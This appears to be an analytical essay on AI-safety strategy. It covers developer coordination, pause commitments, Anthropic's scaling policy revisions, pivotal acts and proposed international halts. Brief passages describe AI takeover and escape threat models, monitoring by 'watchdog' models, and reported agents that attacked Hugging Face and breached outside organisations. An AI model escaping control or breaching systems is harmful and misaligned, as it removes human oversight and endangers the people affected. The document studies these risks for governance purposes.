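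Only one developer needs to succeed for an alignment method to be invented, but avoiding dangerous deployment requires every developer to hold back. If five developers each have an independent 10% chance of finding a method, the chance that at least one succeeds is 41%. If each independently has a 90% chance of holding back, the chance that all five do so is only 59%. Raising that to 90% would require each developer to be about 98% likely to hold back. Adding developers makes invention more likely but makes restraint by all of them less likely. With twenty developers, the chance that someone finds a method rises to 88%, while the chance that all hold back falls to 12%.

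| Success condition | Whose performance decides |
|---|---|
| Inventing an alignment method | the best research team |
| Demonstrating that a danger is real | the best investigators, if others believe them |
| Applying a known method | the least careful developer able to build a dangerous system |
| Holding back | the least careful developer able to build a dangerous system |
| Protecting a dangerous model from theft | the least secure organisation with a copy |
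| National regulation | each country's own government |
| International limits | the least willing state able to build such systems |

Developers also influence one another. A shared safety culture could make them more likely to hold back together, but one developer's haste can lead others to rush. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players were more likely to choose unsafe development when they were behind, and they also responded to their opponent's last move. A laboratory game is very different from decision-making in a company, but the result suggests that a careless developer increases the danger from others as well as creating its own.

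Hirshleifer's theory predicts that people will shirk least in worst-performer tasks, because anyone who does less than the others ruins the result for himself too. Harrison and Hirshleifer reported strong experimental support for this in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*. The finding is less encouraging for AI because the incentives differ. A farmer who neglects his dike saves some labour but floods his own fields, whereas a developer who deploys a dangerous system may expect large profits and may not believe in the danger. Shirking is worst in best-performer tasks, where everyone can wait for someone else to do the work, so a minority willing to pay for neglected alignment research can make a great difference.

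### Leads, chips and methods that travel

A large lead makes restraint depend on a single developer. If only one company can build a dangerous system, and it is 90% likely to hold back, the chance of restraint is 90% instead of 59% while the lead lasts. But if that company is careless, its rivals' caution does not help.

Restricting access to advanced chips reduces the number of companies that can build dangerous systems. Suppose twenty companies could build them, but the governments that control the most advanced chips prevent seventeen from getting enough. If each company independently has a 90% chance of holding back, the chance that all three remaining companies do so is 73%, compared with 12% for all twenty. The outcome then depends heavily on how well a few governments enforce their controls and on whether dangerous systems continue to need large numbers of chips.

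If a safe method is easy to adopt, the same number of developers must still behave safely, but each needs less competence to do so. A company that could never have invented the method may still use it, especially if the method also improves its product. If the method raises each of five developers' chance of behaving safely from 90% to 99%, the chance that all five do so is 95%. A method that makes a system slower or more expensive will spread less easily, because the developers in the greatest hurry have the most reason to leave it out.

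### Karnofsky's case for muddling through

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, argued in *Success without dignity* (2023) that humanity has a greater than 10% chance of avoiding an AI takeover even with very little further competence. He assumed that the groups worried about misalignment would grow no larger and make no surprising discoveries.

In his story, developers first build AI systems that have roughly human ability and happen to be safe. He thinks this could be easy. Training on human text might teach a system what its supervisors want, and a little training by reward might then lead it to act accordingly. Developers could train "watchdog" models to argue that other models are dangerous, provoke bad behaviour in order to correct it, and train systems on their own internal states. None of this requires a breakthrough, though he admits it requires luck.

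Safe systems would then greatly outnumber dangerous ones and could help solve the remaining safety problems. They might find an alignment method that works for much stronger AI, produce evidence of danger that persuades governments to impose standards, or make computers secure enough to contain very capable systems. Restraint would no longer depend entirely on the least careful developer, because that developer's system would face the combined efforts of many safe ones.

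Karnofsky considers three objections:

- AI might pass from human level to far beyond it before safe systems have had time to help.
- Human-level ability might itself require ambitious goals that nobody intended.
- A few dangerous systems might be able to cause a catastrophe however many safe ones oppose them.

He thinks each of the three is less than 50% likely to be right. But if each independently has a 40% chance of being right and any one would be fatal, the chance of escaping all three is only 22%. This is consistent with his claim, which he warns readers not to treat as a reason to relax.

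One part of the story is out of date. Karnofsky described leading models as trained heavily on text and very little by reward, and guessed that this would change for the worse. By 2026, training by reward had become important enough that OpenAI made it the subject of its August pause.

He also argues from history that most successful ventures look like "dumpster fires" from close up, citing the eradication of smallpox and the absence of nuclear war since 1945. He adds that a bed net full of holes can still prevent malaria. These examples show that untidy efforts can succeed, but he chose them because they did, and the smallpox campaign could recover from its mistakes. His practical conclusion is more modest and easier to defend. If the outcome is uncertain, small improvements in research, security, standards and public communication can all raise the odds, so a minority can be useful without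 solving everything.

### Ten people in a careless company

Buck Shlegeris, who leads Redwood Research, imagines a less favourable situation in *Ten people on the inside* (2025). A company rushing to build powerful AI only claims to take the danger of misalignment seriously, but ten of its employees really do. They can gather evidence of risk, introduce safety measures, and do alignment research. They have little political influence, so their work must use few resources and not get in their colleagues' way. Shlegeris sometimes imagines them with 3% of the company's computing power.

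Such a small group could matter because, in a worst-performer task, the overall risk depends mostly on the least careful developer. Shlegeris describes a careful developer as one that wants less than a 1% chance of its AI escaping in the first year of deployment. Suppose four developers roughly meet that standard, with a 1% risk each, while a fifth has a 30% risk. The chance of at least one escape is 33%. Making the four careful developers perfectly safe would reduce it only to 30%, but ten people who halved the risk at the careless developer would reduce it to 18%. Where these people are matters as much as their ability. Arkhipov, for example, could calm the captain of B-59 because he was aboard.

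If the leading company is irresponsible, Shlegeris suggests that responsible companies behind it should concentrate on safety research the leader can adopt. If several companies are equally advanced and some are irresponsible, the ten should concentrate on preventing a disaster at their own company and leave generally useful research to people elsewhere.

Several readers thought he had overestimated what the ten could do. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, replied that almost no useful measure leaves everyone else's work unaffected. He expected the group to get about 0.3% of the computing power, or perhaps 1% if its members were unusually well chosen. Others warned that the company might keep its teams from sharing information, stop hiring people who worry about misalignment, or use AI to run its most important project with a tiny trusted staff. Shah conceded that the group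 could monitor the company's own use of its models after the fact and do useful work with 0.3% of the computing power. The ten could accomplish the most in a company that was careless but not hostile to them, and much less in one whose leaders saw safety staff as an obstacle.

### Why one careful project does not stop the next

Yudkowsky argues that a careful project's own good behaviour cannot be enough. In *AGI ruin* (2022), he supposes that two years after the leading developer can destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. As computing power and knowledge spread, weaker and weaker actors eventually gain the same ability. Restraint by every powerful actor only postpones the danger, unless progress in both hardware and software stops everywhere.

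Building a weak but safe system does not solve the problem either, because the next developer can still build a stronger one. In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, Yudkowsky argues that the same problem applies to groups of cooperating projects, and even to a few major governments if they are unwilling to start nuclear wars over the issue. In his view, someone else would still build AGI between three months and two years later. He concludes that the careful project would have to use its own AGI for a "pivotal act", a single step powerful enough to stop all other AGI projects.

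The reasoning about numbers is sound. If the leader and five followers are each 90% likely to hold back, all six do so 53% of the time, and every newcomer lowers the figure. But "two years" and "five others" are guesses. The conclusion also depends on the newcomers arriving in much the same world as the leader did, with no better defences, laws or safety methods. In Karnofsky's story, the world is better prepared by then. If people use a delay to make the next developer safer, the delay is more valuable, and a careful project can help without controlling anyone.

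### How competent the few would have to be

Even a project with a large lead could fail through its own faults. Yudkowsky wrote *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* in November 2017 for an AI researcher who had asked what a good project would look like. It sets out standards for six aspects of a project and grades performance from "token" to "excellent".

| Dimension | What Yudkowsky counts as adequate |
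|---|---|
| Trustworthy command | everyone in charge, including the whole board, understands how difficult and dangerous alignment is |
| Research closure | everyone accepts secrecy, and people see only what they need for their work |
| Operational security | a major government cannot steal the work unnoticed without an exceptional effort |
| Commitment to the common good | the leaders put avoiding harm to humanity before their own good ideas |
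| Alignment mindset | the technical lead can devise deep new safety measures and has almost unlimited authority to apply them |
| Resources | the project is two years ahead of everyone else |

He demands secrecy and a lead because he expects a period of at least a year in which the project's AGI is not yet safe enough to do anything that would prevent others from causing disaster. During that year, anyone who obtained the code could remove its safeguards, run it at full power and destroy the world. A theft or a leak would therefore be fatal, and a rival only months behind would have its own AGI before the project could safely use its AGI to prevent a disaster.

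Strength in one dimension does not make up for weakness in another. When a project with strict secrecy merges with one that has looser secrecy, the merged project has the looser secrecy, and Yudkowsky says much the same of the other dimensions. Merging the best developers could therefore reduce the number of competitors and still produce a project that fails his test.

He regards alignment mindset as the hardest requirement to meet, because people who lack it cannot tell who has it. At the time he thought a new project would essentially have to rely on himself or Soares, though he did not rule out one under Christiano. The difficulty is real, since someone who judges safety research poorly will also judge poorly whom to hire. But it makes the standard nearly impossible for an outsider to apply, and leaves him as one of the few people who can judge whether a project meets it.

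Yudkowsky judged that no developer met these standards in 2017, and at least two of the standards look no closer to being met now. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each released or announced a new leading model in September 2026, so it is doubtful that anyone is two years ahead. Rivalry between them also makes a common command unlikely. Most of these requirements follow from the assumption that one leak or one error would kill everyone, so someone who expects alignment to be easier, or expects several chances to correct mistakes, can reasonably set a lower standard.

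### Good intentions and the right to decide

Competent people who mean well can still do harm by acting separately. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) describes a group in which any member can take a step that affects everyone. If each member acts on their own judgement, the group will take the step too often, even if all are altruistic, because the member who most underestimates the harm will go ahead.

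Suppose releasing a certain model would do one unit of net harm. Five developers each estimate its effect, with errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one unit, and each will release it if their estimate is positive. A lone developer would release it 16% of the time. If the five developers' errors are unrelated, the chance that at least one releases it is 58%, but this would fall to about 3% if they agreed to follow the majority. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that AI development may have this structure, with the least cautious actor deciding the outcome.

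The curse applies to the cautious minority too. A group convinced that it alone understands the danger could be mistaken when it leaks a rival's secrets or uses a powerful AI to stop everyone else. In the published version of their paper, *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), the three philosophers propose a general rule that discourages acting alone in such cases. But majorities can share a mistake, and *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* points out that the philosophers concede that history does not clearly support their rule.

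A competent minority can be right and still lack legitimacy. A developer needs nobody's permission to hold back its own system, but if it stops everyone else from building AGI, it exercises power over people who never agreed to it. Yudkowsky expects that even a successful project would leave "a central veto authority" in place, because someone would have to keep others from creating an uncontrolled superintelligence. Whoever ran the first safe AGI could then block other uses of such systems for everyone.

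He anticipates the democratic objection and calls it self-defeating if it leads to a world where almost all sapient beings cannot vote. His example is a human majority that denies civil rights to vast numbers of future digital people. This is a good argument against letting today's voters settle everything permanently, but it does not show that a small technical group should do so instead, since such a group could exclude the same beings and would be accountable to fewer people. A minority that invents a method and offers it to others avoids most of this problem, which is another advantage of best-performer tasks.

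### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary promise the company adopted in September 2023, offers a practical test. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company defined levels of AI capability and the protections each would require, and committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. In its 2024 revision, Anthropic still described this as "our commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards".

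Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced that unconditional promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Of the industry-wide recommendations, it says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Two promises to delay remain, both for models that could roughly double the pace of AI progress:

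- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make a strong case for safety, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good.

A third provision applies when a competitor adopts a better protection that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost. Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay. The policy contains no promise to delay when a careless rival is close behind, which is when a worst-performer task is hardest.

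The company's main reason is that a pause by one developer could make the world less safe. The developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace, and the responsible one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. In a post about the change, Anthropic (2026) added three practical difficulties. First, its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high. Second, governments had come to favour competitiveness over safety. Third, the strictest protections might be impossible for one company, since the research organisation RAND had judged that security against the most capable state attackers was not currently achievable. According to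 Firstpost, the company also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider.

Whether a careful company should stay in the race depends on its effect on the others. Suppose it has a 2% chance of causing a disaster and four rivals have a 10% chance each. The total risk is about 36%. If it withdraws and nothing else changes, the risk falls to 34%, so withdrawal helps. But if each rival's risk would rise to about 10.5% without its research and example, withdrawing brings no benefit. Anthropic's argument for staying therefore requires only a small influence on the others, though nobody has measured that influence. However, every developer can reason the same way, and if all five regard themselves as the careful one, none will stop.

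Critics were more concerned with trust. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz reported that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believed it had broken its commitments. Some concluded that no laboratory's safety promises were worth anything, and asked why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic could not.

This criticism is strongest against the old promise, which was valuable only because it would bind the company even when keeping it went against its interests. The conditional promises have some merit, because cooperation in a stag hunt requires developers who are willing to wait if others do. But they work only if companies can tell how advanced their rivals are. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites Fudenberg and Koh's model of two competing firms, in which hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain.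 Anthropic also judges for itself whether it has a significant lead. As a partial safeguard, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve a risk report when the danger already posed by other developers is a major factor in the decision to go ahead.

The policy worked better as an example than as a restraint. According to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the 2023 version, and GovAI says such frameworks served as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the European Union. Anthropic also says the policy pushed it to build better filters against help with chemical and biological weapons, which it put into use in May 2025, and that some other companies have introduced similar ones. Others could copy these measures with comparatively little sacrifice, but the promise to stop required a large sacrifice, and no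 rival had to make the same promise.

Anthropic revised the policy three more times by the end of May 2026 without restoring the original pledge. Version 3.1, in April, clarified that the company could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate. Later that month, version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust power to request outside reviews of risk reports and to approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 mainly revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic stopped some of its riskier training for several weeks that summer, after its models breached outside organisations. But its freedom to pause gives rivals less reason to wait than a promise to pause would.

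## How beliefs about competence shape strategy

Anthropic gave up its unconditional promise to pause because it did not expect its rivals to pause too. A company with the same view of the danger might have kept the promise if it expected governments to stop those rivals. Every plan relies on somebody's competence, so people who agree about the risk from AI often disagree about strategy because they disagree about whose competence to trust.

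### A pivotal act by one group

Yudkowsky's pivotal act, in which one project uses its AGI to stop all the others, relies least on existing institutions. He assumes that other developers and governments will not stop in time. His example in *AGI ruin* was a system that destroys all the world's graphics processors, the chips used to train AI. He chose it to show roughly how much power such an act would take, and did not recommend doing it.

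The plan needs one excellent group instead of adequate behaviour from everybody. In the earlier example with twenty developers, the chance that every developer holds back is only 12%. A project with a 15% chance of carrying out a pivotal act may then look like the better option, although a failed attempt could itself cause the catastrophe.

In a 2022 essay, the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch criticised "pivotal act" intentions, meaning a company's plans to use the first AGI to shut down everyone else's projects by force. He argued that such plans give rivals and governments good reason to fear the company, so they may speed up their own work or try to stop the company. The plans also harm the company from within, because colleagues find it hard to trust people who are prepared to impose their will on the world. Critch accepted that someone might have to stop dangerous projects, but denied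 that it had to be the company with the first AGI. That company could instead show others the evidence and let legitimate authorities act.

This is a strong objection to announcing such a plan, and keeping it secret would make the project even less accountable. But Critch's alternative works only if governments will act on evidence in time, which Soares doubts because of how they behaved after the pandemic.

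### A careful developer at the frontier

Anthropic's strategy assumes that companies will copy good practice when it benefits them. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, calls this a "Race to the Top". A careful company publishes its safety methods for others to use, and its reputation attracts good staff. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. He reports that after a few recruits do this, the other companies almost always take more interest in that practice.

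He admits that the strategy works best for a company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field, which is the usual objection. *A playbook for AI risk reduction* noted that many people who worried about existential risk assumed that even successful, careful AI projects did more harm than good. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi argues that Anthropic draws others into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to be responsible. He thinks the second race doesn't make up for the first, because even Anthropic's best practices are "woefully inadequate", and that a company in second place could set the same example.

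Amodei gives no figures for the effect on recruitment, and he is judging his own company. The history of Anthropic's scaling policy suggests that companies copy an example when it is easy to follow. Rivals adopted safety frameworks, and some introduced similar filters. At the Seoul summit, several also promised not to develop or deploy models whose risks they could not contain. But each company set its own limits, and Anthropic has since dropped its unconditional promise. The strategy is therefore more convincing as a way to spread safety methods than as a way to secure restraint.

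### An international halt

MIRI spent most of its history on technical alignment research. In January 2024 it announced that it would put policy and public communication first, because it thought alignment research was extremely unlikely to succeed in time. Yudkowsky had called for a worldwide shutdown the year before. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon.

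In November 2025, MIRI's governance researchers published a draft agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China. The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations, a hundredth of the size at which Biden's order had required companies to report them. Owners would have to keep all but small clusters of advanced chips where inspectors could monitor them, and governments would restrict research into more efficient AI.

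Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, supports restraint but doubts that it can last for decades, because a small team can develop better algorithms in secret even if inspectors can find data centres. He cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, if the leaders stopped, a group with a tenth of their computing power would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. Progress would probably slow during a halt because researchers would have fewer chips for experiments, although AI systems that do research could speed it up. Carlsmith guesses that a large coalition could be reasonably confident of preventing the most dangerous systems for at least a few years.

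Whether a few years would be enough depends on how people use them. Yudkowsky and Soares want to enhance human intelligence and leave alignment to the enhanced people. Carlsmith expects most ways of doing this to take more than a decade, because researchers would have to change human brains and then wait for the enhanced people to do the work. He would use a shorter delay to have AI systems do much of the alignment research, an approach MIRI considers too dangerous or too unlikely to succeed.

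A halt also needs a way to end. Within one country, a regulator can examine a company's secrets and approve its next system without building any AI itself, much as an aviation authority certifies aircraft. Rival states have no such neutral regulator. If Chinese officials sat on the body that examined an American project, the US government would expect the project's algorithms to reach the Chinese government immediately. A treaty that only forbids development avoids this problem, but Carlsmith thinks governments are less likely to adopt a treaty that offers no way to get new systems approved. If one country enforced the rules on everyone else instead, it might also come to control the most powerful systems. This concentration of power is his main worry about restraint, and the best objection to a halt for anyone who accepts that AI could cause extinction.

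Even if everyone complies with a delay, people die in the meantime of diseases that safe superintelligence might cure, and humanity stays exposed to other threats. Carlsmith puts these risks at about 0.75% a year for an individual and 0.1% a year for civilization. On his simple model, another year of delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk from misaligned AI by at least 0.1 to 1 percentage points, depending on how much weight future generations get. He expects the early years of a delay to achieve this easily, but thinks a delay lasting several decades might not.

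### Why MIRI asks so much of governments it distrusts

MIRI wants governments to agree on one of the most demanding treaties in history, despite its low opinion of them, because it rates the alternatives even lower and because a halt depends on fewer things going right. By contrast, *We need breadth-first AI safety plans* lists eight conditions in the safety plan that Google published in April 2025, and adds that the full list is much longer.

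The more certain people are that institutions are poor, the more they should favour a plan with few requirements, even if each one is very hard to meet. In the example's incompetent world, where each condition has a 20% chance, a plan that needs five conditions succeeds about 0.03% of the time, while a plan that needs two succeeds 4% of the time. Even if those two had only a 10% chance each, the shorter plan would succeed 1% of the time, about thirty times as often as the longer one. In the competent world the difference is small, since five conditions all hold 77% of the time and two hold 90% of the time.

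Enforcing a halt also requires easier judgements than supervising the construction of superintelligence. Officials would have to count chips and inspect buildings rather than recognise a sound alignment method, which experts cannot yet do reliably. Public pressure cannot make alignment easier, though it can change what governments are willing to do.

The argument has a weakness, however, because a halt has to survive every year until people can safely end it. If a treaty had a 5% chance of collapsing each year, it would have only a 36% chance of lasting twenty years. Each year effectively adds a requirement, so the long halt that Yudkowsky and Soares need may have many. New START expired although both sides had spent years inspecting each other's missiles. MIRI's distrust of governments is a good reason to prefer a simple rule, but it is also a reason to expect governments not to keep that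 rule for long.

### Better institutions in general

A fourth strategy is to improve how institutions reason and make decisions, so that they handle AI and other problems better. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours has long recommended work on improving decision-making in important institutions. This strategy assumes that competence is low but can rise. It is most attractive if competence is a common factor, because one reform could then help with alignment, governance and restraint.

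Suppose that reformers in the two-world example raise the chance of a competent world from 40% to 45%. Alternatively, specialists concentrate on one condition and raise its overall chance from 50% to 76%, by making it certain in the competent world and 60% likely in the incompetent one. The results depend on how many of the five conditions have to hold:

| Conditions that must hold | Before | Competent world more likely | One condition improved |
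|---|---|---|---|
| all 5 | 31% | 35% | 33% |
| at least 3 of 5 | 43% | 48% | 47% |
| at least 1 of 5 | 80% | 82% | 90% |

If all five conditions must be met, a modest rise in general competence does more good than a huge improvement in one condition, because the other four are still likely to fail in the incompetent world. If meeting any one condition is enough, the huge improvement does much more good, because it gives the incompetent world a safeguard that usually works. Someone who agrees with Soares that every condition must be met therefore has more reason to favour general reform than someone who relies on layers of protection.

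The table leaves out cost. If all five conditions must hold, the general reform adds about 2.3 times as much to the chance of success as the specialised work does, so it is the better investment only if it costs less than 2.3 times as much. Nobody has good estimates of either cost. It is also much clearer how to spend money on alignment research or tracking chips than how to make a civilization five percentage points more likely to be competent. The example also ignores the possibility that general competence speeds up AI development.

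The most serious objection to this strategy is the time it takes. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. He writes that in four years AI models have gone from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Reforms of the civil service or the voting system usually take longer than that. A more practical version of the strategy is to build the few institutions that AI requires, such as a body that can verify a slowdown, before anyone needs them.

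### The calls to slow down in 2026

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for controlling the pace of AI development. Their statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), says that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.

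The letter's signatories asked for ways to coordinate later and did not ask anyone to change pace now, as Zvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. This request was narrower than the call to slow down described in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026), and it let people with very different views sign the letter. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but preferred a prepared response to a panicked one. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the letter.

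Amodei was among those who signed, and in September he went further. He had written in January that it was "deeply unclear" whether society's systems were mature enough for the power that AI would bring (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026), and he now argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers had to slow down (Amodei, 2026). AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months agents like those that attacked Hugging Face could take over computers across the internet. He thought that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones, but that an extra year or two to study current models could greatly reduce the risk.

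His plan has three steps: outside evaluators inside each company, agreed limits among developers in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. He uses "pacing" to mean giving safety work enough time. His stated reasons for rejecting a complete halt are that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that developers can build it safely. Only the first reason depends on distrust of other governments, so Zvi wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined, and presumes he would not.

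Other developers responded favorably. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, backed the proposal, while Elon Musk thought research was unlikely to slow but companies could hold back what they developed. Governments were less receptive. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Donald Trump refused to slow down and that China's *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. China's suspicion is understandable, since The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* notes that Amodei also wants to restrict the country's access to advanced chips.

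In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that a commercial race was dangerous but questioned whether the industry should regulate itself. Anthropic was leading that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November after the sale, partly answers this by proposing a law. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, the law would let the government block unsafe models and might make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build a stronger one. Two members of Congress, Greg Casar and Bernie Sanders, want to ban superintelligence outright.

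Anthropic has delayed training its next model by far less than the year or two that Amodei thinks would make a large difference. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* reports that the company has pushed back the start of training by six weeks, to January 2027. It also reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model before using the results to improve later ones, and that six METR researchers have worked with Anthropic's new models since mid-October. The Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол* says that Anthropic and OpenAI have both continued to release leading models.

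The first step of the plan has also proved harder than it sounded. Zvi writes that developers have given evaluators less than an employee's full access, partly to protect trade secrets. If secrecy limits even inspectors a company has invited, it will be a much greater obstacle to inspections between the United States and China.

### Whether pessimism fulfils itself

Carlsmith warns that assuming a rival will rush can make it happen. His stag-hunt example, with extinction risks of 50% if a country builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does and 10% if neither rushes, shows how much pessimism this takes. Suppose that when both rush, each is equally likely to finish first, so the risk is 55%. If *q* is the chance that the rival waits, a country that cares only about survival should wait when

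10*q* + 60(1 − *q*) < 50*q* + 55(1 − *q*)

which is true whenever *q* is above about 11%. Even a fairly pessimistic government should therefore wait. But governments also care who wins. If this one considers a world run by its rival half as bad as extinction, and a world they share a quarter as bad, it should wait only if *q* is above 46%. Two such governments that each give the other a 50% chance of waiting will both wait, while two that each put the chance at 40% will both rush. Either pair will feel that events have proved it right.

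Pessimism can do the same damage within a country. Carlsmith regards a lack of political will as the main obstacle to restraint, and people who are sure that politicians will never act have little reason to lobby them. The employees' letter countered such pessimism by showing how many people in the industry shared the concern. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who signed it, valued it for creating common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. Describing a good outcome in detail may help too. The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, published a "Plan A" in July 2026 that Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) calls a wish list rather than a prediction.

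Beliefs have less influence on other parts of the problem. Confidence in treaties does not make secret research easier to detect, and it could do harm if it led a country to wait while its rival cheated. Pessimism about institutions does not always lead to resignation, since MIRI responded to it by campaigning for a treaty. A government unsure of its rival can offer to slow down on the condition that the other side does the same and lets inspectors check. If the rival refuses, the government has lost little and has learned more about the rival's intentions than it could have by assuming the worst.
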